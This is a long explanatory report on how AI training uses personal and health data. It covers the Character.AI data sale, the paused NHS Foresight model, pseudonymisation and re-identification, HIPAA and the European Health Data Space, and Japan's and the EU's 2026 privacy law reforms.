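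The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was set up the day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. The judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. They also said that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The $10 million offer put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

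Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer gets adults' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

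Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and people will keep their characters and conversations. This benefits users who want to stay, but they shared their conversations with one company and must now trust another, whose later uses of the data they can't foresee. A five-year retention period carries the same risk, since a developer may change its policy or owner in that time.

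Leaving out minors' accounts protects only the minors the company has identified. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which gave teenagers a reason to claim to be older. The chats of any who did may pass to the buyer as adults' data. The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones argues that the court should first find out how the company built them, because it may have used data it had no right to collect. If it trained them on minors' conversations, the buyer will get whatever the models learned from those conversations, even without the accounts.

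## The NHS Foresight model and health records

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training Foresight, a model that predicts medical events, on the records of about 57 million people in England. They had not asked the patients for consent, relying instead on removing names and working inside a secure computer system belonging to NHS England, which runs the country's public health service. Within a month, doctors' representatives objected that general practitioners (GPs) had supplied some of the data for research on COVID-19. NHS England paused the project and has not restarted it.

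### What the model learns

Hospitals and GPs record much of what happens to a patient as standard codes for diagnoses, operations, prescriptions and vaccinations. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dating from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives figures of 51 million patients and 13 billion events, so they may describe different versions of the data.

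Foresight treats each code as a language model treats a word. It predicts the next event in a person's history from the events so far. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that used software to turn doctors' written notes into codes. The national version had only the codes, though the team hoped to add notes, blood tests and scans later.

To estimate a patient's risk, the researchers can have the model continue the same history many times and count how often an event appears:

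risk ≈ simulated futures that contain the event ÷ all simulated futures

If 120 of 1,000 simulated futures include a hospital admission within a year, the estimated risk is 12%. Chance variation between simulations adds an error of about one percentage point (√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.01). Running more simulations reduces that error but does not test whether the model is right, so the researchers compare its predictions with what later happened to real patients.

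The team hoped to forecast demand for hospital beds, find patients at high risk before they fell ill, and simulate clinical trials. A national dataset also covers enough people with rare diseases or from small minorities to study each group separately.

The researchers worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved users can analyse records but not download them, and staff check results before releasing them. The trained model also had to stay in the environment. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power but, according to NHS England, could not see the records or the model.

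### Why GPs objected

*Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice in England is legally responsible for its patients' records and decides how to share them. During the pandemic, the government required practices to supply coded records to a central collection. Until 2026, NHS England could share that collection only for COVID-19 research.

Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known anyone was training an AI model on GP data. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

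The defence was that Foresight was COVID-19 research. NHS England's case study describes Foresight's aim as predicting health outcomes following the pandemic. But the same page lists expanding beyond COVID-19 among the next steps, and the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, mentioned heart attacks and new diagnoses in general.

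The defence has some merit. The pandemic delayed cancer treatment and left people with lasting heart and lung problems, so a study of its effects needs more than infection records. However, a model trained to predict 40,000 kinds of event learns about diabetes and depression whatever its developers plan to use it for. NHS England could restrict the questions researchers used Foresight to answer, but the training had already used the data for a much broader purpose. This is harder to reconcile with purpose limitation than an ordinary study, in which researchers can request only the records relevant to their question.

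Patients had limited ways to refuse. England has a national opt-out from the use of confidential health records for research and planning, and a separate one that stops a GP practice from passing on the records it holds. *New Scientist* reported in May 2025 that the national opt-out did not apply to Foresight because the data were de-identified, although NHS England left out GP records covered by the second opt-out.

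### After the pause

In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO, arguing that NHS England could not show it had followed its own approval procedures for the project. The ICO does not appear to have published its findings. The fullest account is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access.

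According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was responsible for the data, and accepted the assurance that this was a COVID-19 project. The campaigners say that Foresight never went to the independent group that advises NHS England on data requests. Other COVID-19 projects from the same centre went to that group after the pause, and most needed improvements.

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage quoted by medConfidential, they say they had trained several versions of the model and calculated its accuracy on COVID-19 outcomes before they lost access, but had not yet asked to take the results out of the secure environment. Nobody outside that environment can therefore check how well Foresight works. NHS England nevertheless says in its case study that it "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

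The government has since opened the pandemic GP collection to other research. From February 2026, NHS England must share the records with approved studies whose participants have explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent and can lawfully take part (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England have applied. GP representatives still worried that the consent rule would not be upheld in practice, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*. The change does not help Foresight, because most of the people in its data never joined a study.

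### How pseudonymisation works

Suppose a hospital and a GP practice each hold records on the same woman, and a researcher needs to connect them without learning who she is. A typical system does this in four steps:

1. It deletes her name, address and telephone number.
2. It replaces her NHS number with a code, which it computes from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so her records still link up.
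3. It makes other details less precise, for example by keeping her year of birth instead of the date, and a district instead of a postcode.
4. It stores the key where researchers cannot reach it.

The secret key is essential because there are at most a billion possible NHS numbers. Each has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. Without a key, anyone who knew the formula could compute the code for every possible number and use the resulting list to look up the woman's number from her code.

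These steps hide the woman's identifiers but leave her history intact, and the history can identify her just as clicks can identify someone in a browsing log. About 11,500 women give birth in England in a typical week, and perhaps 40 of them have their next baby in one particular week two and a half years later. If a colleague knows both weeks and that she broke her wrist the following June, probably only her record matches. The colleague can then read the rest of it, including a psychiatric admission she had never mentioned.

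Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested this in 2013 using hospital records without names that Washington State sold for $50. She collected 81 newspaper reports about people taken to hospital, many of them after accidents, and found that 35 matched exactly one record. Foresight's researchers worked under much tighter controls than she did, and in the UK it is a crime to re-identify such data without permission. Those controls lower the chance that someone will try to identify patients, but they do not make the patients' histories less distinctive. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the ICO and the researchers agree that Foresight's data remain personal.

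### EDPS v SRB: one dataset, two legal answers

If a hospital gives coded records to a developer but keeps the key, European law may treat the records as personal data for the hospital and anonymous data for the developer. The leading case is the CJEU's September 2025 ruling on comments that the Single Resolution Board shared with Deloitte.

*Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, published by datenschutz notizen, explains that the Board had replaced each name with a random code that only the Board could link back to a person. Some commenters complained that the Board had never named Deloitte as a recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the CJEU then set that judgment aside.

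The CJEU held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands only if Deloitte could identify those authors, but the Board's duty to name recipients did not depend on this. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

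This is potentially a large change for AI developers. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* notes that the earlier assumption was that coded data stayed personal as long as anybody held the key. A developer that cannot identify anyone may now train on coded records without needing a legal basis under the GDPR. But the hospital still needs a lawful ground for sharing the records, and it must tell patients who will receive them.

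The argument that worked in Deloitte's favour is harder to apply to medical histories. Deloitte had received short opinions about a bank, whereas a developer with five years of dated diagnoses has far more to match against newspapers, social media or its own customer accounts. A company that runs a search engine or a phone network could find it especially hard to show that it has no realistic way to identify patients. The developer's legal position also changes if it passes the records to someone who can identify them. The ruling does not bind the UK, and EU member states have proposed a new article on pseudonymisation.

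### American de-identification and European permits

US restrictions on using health records depend mainly on what the record contains. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors may do with patient records, but its privacy rule does not cover de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify records in either of two ways.

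Under the "safe harbor" method, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must group everyone aged 90 or over together, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the "expert determination" method, a specialist in statistics certifies that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

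Safe harbor is inexpensive and predictable, and it stops simple attacks well. In a test for the US government around 2010, researchers tried to match about 15,000 records de-identified this way with commercial marketing data and correctly identified two people. They did not try to use what acquaintances might know, or newspapers might report, about a patient's illnesses. The method would make the data unsuitable for a model like Foresight, which has to learn whether a stroke came two days or ten months after an operation. A developer who needs the timing must normally use an expert, and experts can disagree about what counts as a very small risk of re-identification.

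Once the records are de-identified, a hospital can sell them for any purpose, and HIPAA gives patients no right to refuse. Patients also have difficulty challenging such sharing in court. The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google years of coded records that included dates of treatment, for research on predictive models. A former patient sued both in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by comparing the dates with location data from patients' phones. A federal appeals court rejected his case in 2023, largely because he did not claim that Google had tried to identify anyone.

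The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, controls how health records are used as well as the records themselves. Most of its rules on research will take effect in March 2029. A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, stating what data it needs and why. Permitted purposes include training and testing AI systems, but not advertising or refusing someone insurance or a job.

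| | HIPAA de-identification | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the use lawful | Removal of listed identifiers, or an expert's certificate | A permit for a stated purpose |
| Who checks | The hospital or an expert it hires | A public body |
| Where the data go | Wherever the hospital sends them | A secure environment; only anonymous results may leave |
| Can patients refuse? | Not under HIPAA | Yes, without giving reasons, though countries may make exceptions for important public uses |

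The European system would have suited Foresight better because the team could have applied openly to train a general medical model, without having to present it as COVID-19 research. But patients who opt out after a project receives its permit cannot withdraw their data from that project. The access body must also decide whether a trained model counts as an anonymous result, and a model that has memorised patient data does not.

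Public permits would also have exposed the flaws in an earlier British deal. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury using a standard NHS formula, not a trained model. The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reports that the ICO ruled, after a year-long investigation, that the arrangement broke data protection law. The regulator found that the hospitals had not told patients enough about it, but did not fine them. Foresight's researchers avoided the worst of these problems because they used coded records that never left NHS England's system. Both projects still went wrong by stretching a purpose that patients or doctors had accepted (treatment for Streams, the pandemic for Foresight) to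 cover the development of a new product.

### Do refusals bias the data?

Researchers who want to use records without consent argue that refusals bias medical studies and that the resulting errors cost lives. The size of the error depends on two things:

error = r × (a − b)

Here r is the share of people missing from the data, a is the average among those who remain, and b is the average among the missing. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* gives the national opt-out rate as 5.62% on 31 May 2026. At that rate, if 10% of the people in a dataset have diabetes and 15% of those who opted out do, the true share is about 10.3%, so the dataset understates it by about 0.3 percentage points. Losing 5.62% of the records also widens the margin of error by about 3%. If all 57 million people were vaccinated, a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would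 affect 570 people, and about 538 of them would still be in the data.

The error is much larger when researchers must first get each person's consent. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 and recruited 5.5% of them. Members in their early seventies died at roughly half the rate of the general population at that age. Joining required a visit to a clinic, which is easier for healthy people, so consent explains only part of the gap.

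A Canadian stroke registry had a worse problem in the early 2000s. In one phase it enrolled about half of the eligible patients. Of those enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. The death rate among all eligible patients was therefore about 14%, twice the rate among those enrolled. Many patients were missing because they had died or gone home before a nurse could ask for their consent, or were too ill to answer, not because they had refused. In a 2009 review of 17 studies of medical records, Michelle Kho and colleagues found that people who consented often differed from those who didn't, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

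This evidence is a good reason not to require opt-in consent for every study of records, but it does little to justify overriding people who have opted out. medConfidential (2026) goes too far in saying that if a project fails for lack of another 2–5% of the data, "it would have failed anyway", because refusals can cluster. If 30% of a small ethnic group opted out, the same difference in diabetes would produce an error of 1.5 points for that group. It would be better for researchers to look for such clusters and report them than to assume that every refusal is dangerous.

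The claim about lives is also hard to test on Foresight, which has no published results. The RECOVERY trial obtained consent from patients or their representatives, and found in 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third. Studies of rare side effects, however, need records from whole populations.

If a national model is trained on nearly everyone's records, hospitals would be using it on the same people it was trained on, which can introduce errors. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports tests on four large datasets of heart traces, chest X-rays and health records. Including a patient's old records in the training data could significantly change a model's predictions for that patient, sometimes decades afterwards. Where a patient's health had not changed, the model seemed more accurate than it really was. The effect became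 rarer and weaker with time. These results weaken the assurance that training draws only general patterns from the population, since a person's own record can affect the prediction their doctor later sees.

### The reply from trust

The calculation above treats the number of refusals as fixed, but that number depends on how the health service behaves. In 2021 the government planned a central collection of GP records for research and planning. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an August 2026 letter from the health innovation minister, James Frith. According to Frith, the plan raised the national opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. Another 60,000 people opted out in the four months before he wrote. Frith blamed increased media interest and said he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies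 the NHS's main data platform.

Those 60,000 people are only about 0.1% of the population, and nobody has shown that any of them opted out because of Foresight. The 2021 episode is stronger evidence, because researchers lost more records over one badly explained plan than they had through years of ordinary refusals. Overriding the opt-out would keep those records in the data, but it could not recover what patients stop telling their doctors. If a man hides his drinking from his GP because he fears where the note will go, the data will include his record, but the record will be wrong, and he may also get worse treatment.

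Trust is a reason to tell patients how their records are used, keep to stated purposes and honour refusals, but not to ask each patient about every study. Understanding Patient Data found that 27% of respondents believed they had already opted out, about five times the real rate, while 36% did not know that they could. Correcting these misunderstandings might well lead more people to opt out. If 27% of the population did so, matching the share of respondents who thought they already had, respecting their choice would mean accepting an error of about 1.4 points in the diabetes example, up from 0.3.

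## How Japan and the EU are redrawing the line

NHS England could share the GP records only for COVID-19 research, so the Foresight project depended on classifying a general medical model as such research. In July 2026 Japan passed a law that makes some AI training a permitted purpose in itself, without requiring consent. The EU is negotiating a change to the GDPR with a similar aim. Japan's exception depends mainly on what the work produces, while the main clause of the EU proposal depends on whether the work involves AI. As a result, the use of the same public posts can be allowed under one and not the other.

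### What needed consent in Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not require a legal basis for every use of data, as the GDPR does. A company can generally collect and use personal information without consent if it tells people the purpose. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) lists the main acts that do require consent:

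- acquiring sensitive information
- giving personal data to a third party
- transferring it abroad
- changing the stated purpose

Under Japanese law, a developer could train a model on its own customers' records fairly freely, as long as its stated purpose covered training. It normally needed the consent of another company's customers to get that company's records, because the law has no legitimate interest basis for sharing data.

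Web scraping conflicted with Japan's rule that companies generally need consent to collect sensitive information, which includes medical histories and criminal records. A company could already collect such information without consent if the person had made it public, but not if a relative had. In June 2023, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, warned OpenAI to try to keep sensitive information out of the data it collected for training, and to remove any that got through before building a training set.

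The regulator began reviewing the law in November 2023 and set out its plans in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), a policy paper dated 9 January. The Cabinet approved a bill on 7 April, and Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed it on 10 July. The government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some reports date the law to April, when it was still a bill.

### What counts as statistical creation

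The new exception covers what the Act calls "statistical creation". Nakazaki's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* translates the term as "statistical processing". According to the article, the bill's definition requires that the work draw trends or general characteristics from a large volume of information, that the result not include information about individuals, and that the risk to people's rights be low. Training AI can qualify, according to A&O Shearman, but the regulator's rules must also specify the activity.

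Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know how pollen affects its sales of hay fever medicine. It gives a research company five million purchase records, and the company fits a simple formula:

daily sales = a + b × pollen count

The result is two numbers, a and b, which are statistics in the ordinary sense. Nobody could recover any customer's purchase from them. If the chain then tried to work out which named customers have hay fever, it would be producing information about individuals, which the definition excludes.

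A language model is also a set of numbers fitted to data, but if it has memorised a sentence about a named person's illness, it contains more than trends. A literal reading of the definition would exclude such a model, at least until the developer had shown that it does not reproduce those details. The regulator could instead treat all model training as statistical unless the developer is trying to extract facts about individuals. That reading would include nearly every chatbot, so the regulator's choice matters greatly to developers.

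The main dispute in the Diet was about the input data. Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) explains in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告*, a lawyer's newsletter on the debates, that companies will be able to acquire and share even medical histories with names and addresses without consent. A leak from the company analysing these records could harm people even if the results of the analysis are harmless. Finding trends also rarely requires names. A researcher may need an identifier to link one patient's records from two sources, but a code would be enough.

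Each house of the Diet attached a 14-point resolution to the Act. In *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026), Watanabe's law firm describes these resolutions as a preview of the detailed rules.

### Conditions on sharing, and what Japan tightened

A company that uses the exception must publish information about what it is doing. The recipient can use the data only within the published scope and cannot pass them on. These conditions are easy to apply to the pharmacy's records but harder to apply to a trained model, because releasing a model that can reproduce some of the records would in effect pass those records on.

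According to the law firm's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026), the Act lets companies get data more easily but subjects them to more supervision and heavier penalties afterwards.

The Act creates a category for biometric data, such as facial data, that someone can capture cheaply, without special technology and without the subject noticing. A company must tell people in advance what it will use the data for and which feature it measures. People can demand that the company stop using their data, even if it has broken no law. The company also cannot share the data under Japan's opt-out rule, which lets companies pass on personal data unless the person objects. The Act is less strict than Illinois law, which requires written consent, but a company like Clearview would still struggle to give advance notice because it cannot identify people until it has scanned them.

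The previous law had no specific rules on children. Under the new Act, when a company needs consent from someone under 16, or has to notify them, it must in principle deal with a parent or other legal representative. Children can also have their data erased without showing that the company broke the law. But training that qualifies as statistical creation needs no consent, so a developer could apparently use a 14-year-old's post for it without asking a parent.

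The regulator will also be able to impose financial penalties, called surcharges. Until now, a company risked only a criminal penalty, and only if it ignored an order. To impose a surcharge, the regulator must show that the company broke a specified rule, received money or something else of value for breaking it or for stopping, and failed to take reasonable care. The violation must also have affected more than 1,000 people and significantly harmed their rights.

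The surcharge will correspond to what the company received, which makes it a weak deterrent. If a broker illegally sells records for ¥30 million and has a one in four chance of being caught, its expected gain is still:

¥30 million − 0.25 × ¥30 million = ¥22.5 million

Criminal penalties and bad publicity may make up some of the difference. Under the GDPR, by comparison, a fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, however much the company earned from the violation. It is also unclear how the surcharge would apply to a developer that misuses data to train its own model, since the developer isn't paid for the misuse itself.

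Heavier criminal penalties and new offences of improper acquisition take effect on 17 January 2027. Most of the rest, including the exception for creating statistics, the surcharges and the rules on faces and children, will take effect on a date the Cabinet chooses, no later than 17 July 2028.

### How the EU's AI clause disappeared and came back

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would have added AI to the GDPR by name, recognising developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have had to show that using the data was necessary and pass the balancing test. They would also have had to limit the data they used, be open about the use, and give people an unconditional right to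 object.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that coded records might fall outside the GDPR for a company that could not identify anyone from them.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded with a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarises their position. The two regulators opposed the new definition. They also saw no need for the AI article, a view consistent with the EDPB's 2024 opinion, which had already accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training. If lawmakers kept the article, the regulators wanted it to be clearer about the assessment and the right to object, and to require more transparency.

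Meanwhile, the member states were drafting their own position in the Council of the EU. Their first draft dropped the new definition but kept the AI rule, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of technological neutrality, under which the same rules apply whatever tools a company uses.

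The draft of 15 April removed the AI article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled, and the next draft, in May, also left the article out. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written by supporters of the Commission's reforms, criticised member states for moving much of what remained into explanatory passages and EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies as an article does.

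Member states were due to agree on a position in late June. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry group AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and restored the AI article in September, renumbered 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, criticised the Irish draft, saying it had dropped the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The presidency then added a right to object, and member states adopted the text on 21 October.

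| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI and legitimate interest | Included, with an unconditional right to object | Removed | Restored, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Who explains pseudonymisation | The Commission | The EDPB | The EDPB |

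Sources conflict on how Germany voted. noyb wrote that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both may be partly right if noyb meant Germany's support for the AI clause rather than its vote on the whole package. Germany's known complaints were about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, and noyb's *KI* (2026) had reported in September that Germany wanted to go further than the Irish draft and limit people's rights to information and correction, so its vote against the package was not a vote for stricter privacy rules.

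### Whether the clause makes AI use lawful automatically

Article 88bis allows companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when developing or operating an AI system or model. noyb reads this as making such processing automatically lawful, since the company's interest would generally override people's rights. Cornelißen argues that developers would still have to pass a balancing test, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes that test.

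Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the law better. Article 88bis is most naturally read as settling whether developing AI is a legitimate interest, a point the Cologne judges readily accepted for Meta without the article. It leaves open whether the data are necessary and whose interests weigh more. The careless voice-generator company in the EDPB's example should still fail the test. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary on the Commission's version, expected that version to change little because companies would still have to assess each case.

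But noyb's worry is reasonable, because judges may take the article as a hint about the outcome. The Cologne judges already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of the AI Act's preamble, and an article in the GDPR itself would be a stronger signal. ETUCE similarly warns of a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers.

The debate has focused on training, but the word "operation" means the clause would also cover a company that uses AI to sort job applications or summarise customers' emails. As more ordinary software includes a model, the clause would cover more ordinary uses of data.

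The right to object is weaker than in the Commission's text because people must give reasons, as the GDPR ordinarily requires. noyb says the Council's safeguards would apply anyway. That may be slightly unfair, since Cornelißen reports that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. At present it does not cover, for instance, data that a company uses under a contract.

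### Sensitive data left in a training set

The Omnibus also adds an exception to Article 9's prohibition for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets unintentionally. In an April note, the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. A developer that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties.

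This would settle the main dispute between the Cologne and Schleswig courts largely in Meta's favour. It would also be easier to satisfy than the EDPB's July draft, which requires that the developer could not have known in advance what a scrape would contain. Any developer that scrapes social media knows some posts will mention illnesses, but can truthfully say it was not looking for them.

Developers have to delete only the sensitive data they find. If a scrape contains a million posts that reveal someone's illness and a filter finds 95% of them, 50,000 remain. Limiting the duty this way also gives developers a reason not to look very hard. In its text, the Commission tried to prevent this by also requiring measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. A regulator would have to test those measures to know whether they worked.

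After training, filtering the model's answers will often be the only practical option. The Schleswig judges' objection applies here too, since a person may never learn that the training set included a post about her.

### Coded records and cookies

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added Article 25a on pseudonymised data. The article roughly follows the CJEU's Deloitte ruling that coded records are not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify anyone from them, until the recipient passes them to someone who can. A company that handles data on someone else's behalf remains subject to the GDPR regardless, so a developer could not avoid the GDPR by having a contractor do the training.

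The EDPB would explain what counts as adequate pseudonymisation. Browsing histories and medical records should be hard to bring within Article 25a because they are so distinctive.

On cookies, the Commission had proposed letting people set their preferences once in their browser, which websites would have to respect. Member states rejected this and kept the existing consent rule. They would add or clarify several exceptions, which Cornelißen summarises:

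- sending a message over a network
- providing a service the person asked for
- counting a site's own visitors, using anonymous totals
- measuring audiences for media services
- keeping the service or device secure
- measuring adverts chosen to suit the page, without profiling

None of these covers AI training. The pharmacy whose visitor searched for a fungal cream could count its visitors without asking them, but could not use those figures for any other purpose or combine them with outside data. It would still need consent to read a visitor's device to build a clickstream for training. The Council also wants to let people refuse with one click and to bar sites from asking again for the same purpose for four months. Because this rule is in a directive, countries would have two years to put it into their own laws.

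### What the European Parliament has yet to decide

None of this is law. The European Parliament has an equal say with the Council on the proposal, according to Parliament's file on it, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

The two members leading Parliament's work on the Omnibus disagree. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their draft. According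 to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the June version of the draft largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions.

Parliament has to decide whether the GDPR should mention AI and, if so, whether people can object without giving reasons. It also has to decide how far to tolerate leftover sensitive data, whether to accept the article on coded records, and whether to revive the browser setting. The right to object may matter most to ordinary users. An unconditional opt-out would put into law the kind of choice that Meta offered in Europe, which the Cologne judges counted in Meta's favour.

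### Sensitive data for correcting bias

A separate part of the package, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreed text on 13 May 2026. One provision lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

To see why a developer might need this, consider a model that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first. It misses 8% of serious cases. If a tenth of the serious cases involve patients from an ethnic minority, that average could hide a large difference:

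0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%

Here the model misses 5% of serious cases among the majority and 35% among the minority. A developer who does not know the patients' ethnicity sees only the overall miss rate of 8%.

The original AI Act already allowed such checks for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, lending and emergency triage. The new Article 4a extends the permission to other AI systems and models. Developers may use the data only if they need them to find or correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data, withhold them from other companies, and delete them once the bias is corrected. They cannot use patients' ethnicity, for example, to improve the product in general.

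### One set of posts under both laws

Suppose a company copies 200,000 posts that mention illnesses from forums that anyone can read. In one, a woman writes under her own name that she has diabetes. In another, she writes that her brother has it too. A third is by a 15-year-old with epilepsy. The company wants to find out which side effects people mention with which medicines, and it plans to send the posts to a laboratory that will do the analysis for its own research.

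When Japan's exception takes effect, the company can probably do this without asking anyone. It could already collect the woman's post about herself. The post about her brother would have required his consent, but the new exception removes that requirement if the company uses the post only for statistical creation. A finding that 12% of posts about a medicine also mention dizziness does not reveal anything about any one person. The company can also send the posts to the laboratory if it publishes the required information and the laboratory stays within the published scope. The teenager's parents apparently have no say in whether the data is used.

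Under the Council's text, the company could claim a legitimate interest, but it would also need an exception for health data. The exception for leftover sensitive data would not apply, because the company chose these posts for the illnesses they describe. It could argue that the woman and the teenager had manifestly made their own conditions public, although a court might doubt whether a 15-year-old understood the consequences. It could not argue this for the brother. Unless the project qualified for the GDPR's research exception, the company would have to remove every post about someone else's health or get that person's explicit consent.

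Now suppose that a chatbot developer scrapes billions of pages and happens to collect the same three posts. The likely results are reversed:

| | Side-effect study, using posts chosen for their illnesses | General chatbot, using a scrape that happens to include them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Act | Probably no consent needed | Uncertain, because the model may reproduce details about individuals |
| Council's text | Needs an existing exception for health data, which posts about relatives will seldom meet | Probably no consent needed, but the developer must delete the posts if it finds them |

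The European rule guards against the danger created when the side-effect company gathers 200,000 posts about sick people into one list. An insurer or a blackmailer would find that list much more useful than the same posts scattered among billions of pages. The Japanese rule relies on the company and the laboratory to keep the list safe. It seems more sensible if we consider only the results, because the study could warn people about a dangerous medicine and reveals nothing about the brother, while the chatbot might repeat his diagnosis to a stranger.

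### The case for permission by purpose

Both reforms would permit some uses of data based on their purpose, whether or not the people concerned agreed. One reason for this is CIPL's point that how data are used matters more than their category. For example, a diagnosis that is harmless as part of a national average is damaging when an employer sees it. A second reason is that when developers cannot ask everyone, requiring consent may only push them towards weak legal arguments. A clear rule would also spare them years of lawsuits over whether they can rely on legitimate interest.

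Supporters also expect economic gains. Salla thinks European technology companies cannot succeed without access to data. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, replies that the main beneficiaries would be Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have already collected the most data. He has the better argument about Article 88bis, because permission to use data most helps companies that already have it. Japan's exception should help newcomers more, because it removes the need for consent when one company shares data with another.

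A purpose is also hard to verify. An outsider can check whether a dataset contains names, but not what its owner intends to do with it. Meta promised its employees that it would use their recordings only to train models, and the employees had no way to check. Japan's rule at least requires companies to publish what they are doing, so the regulator can compare their later conduct with what they published.

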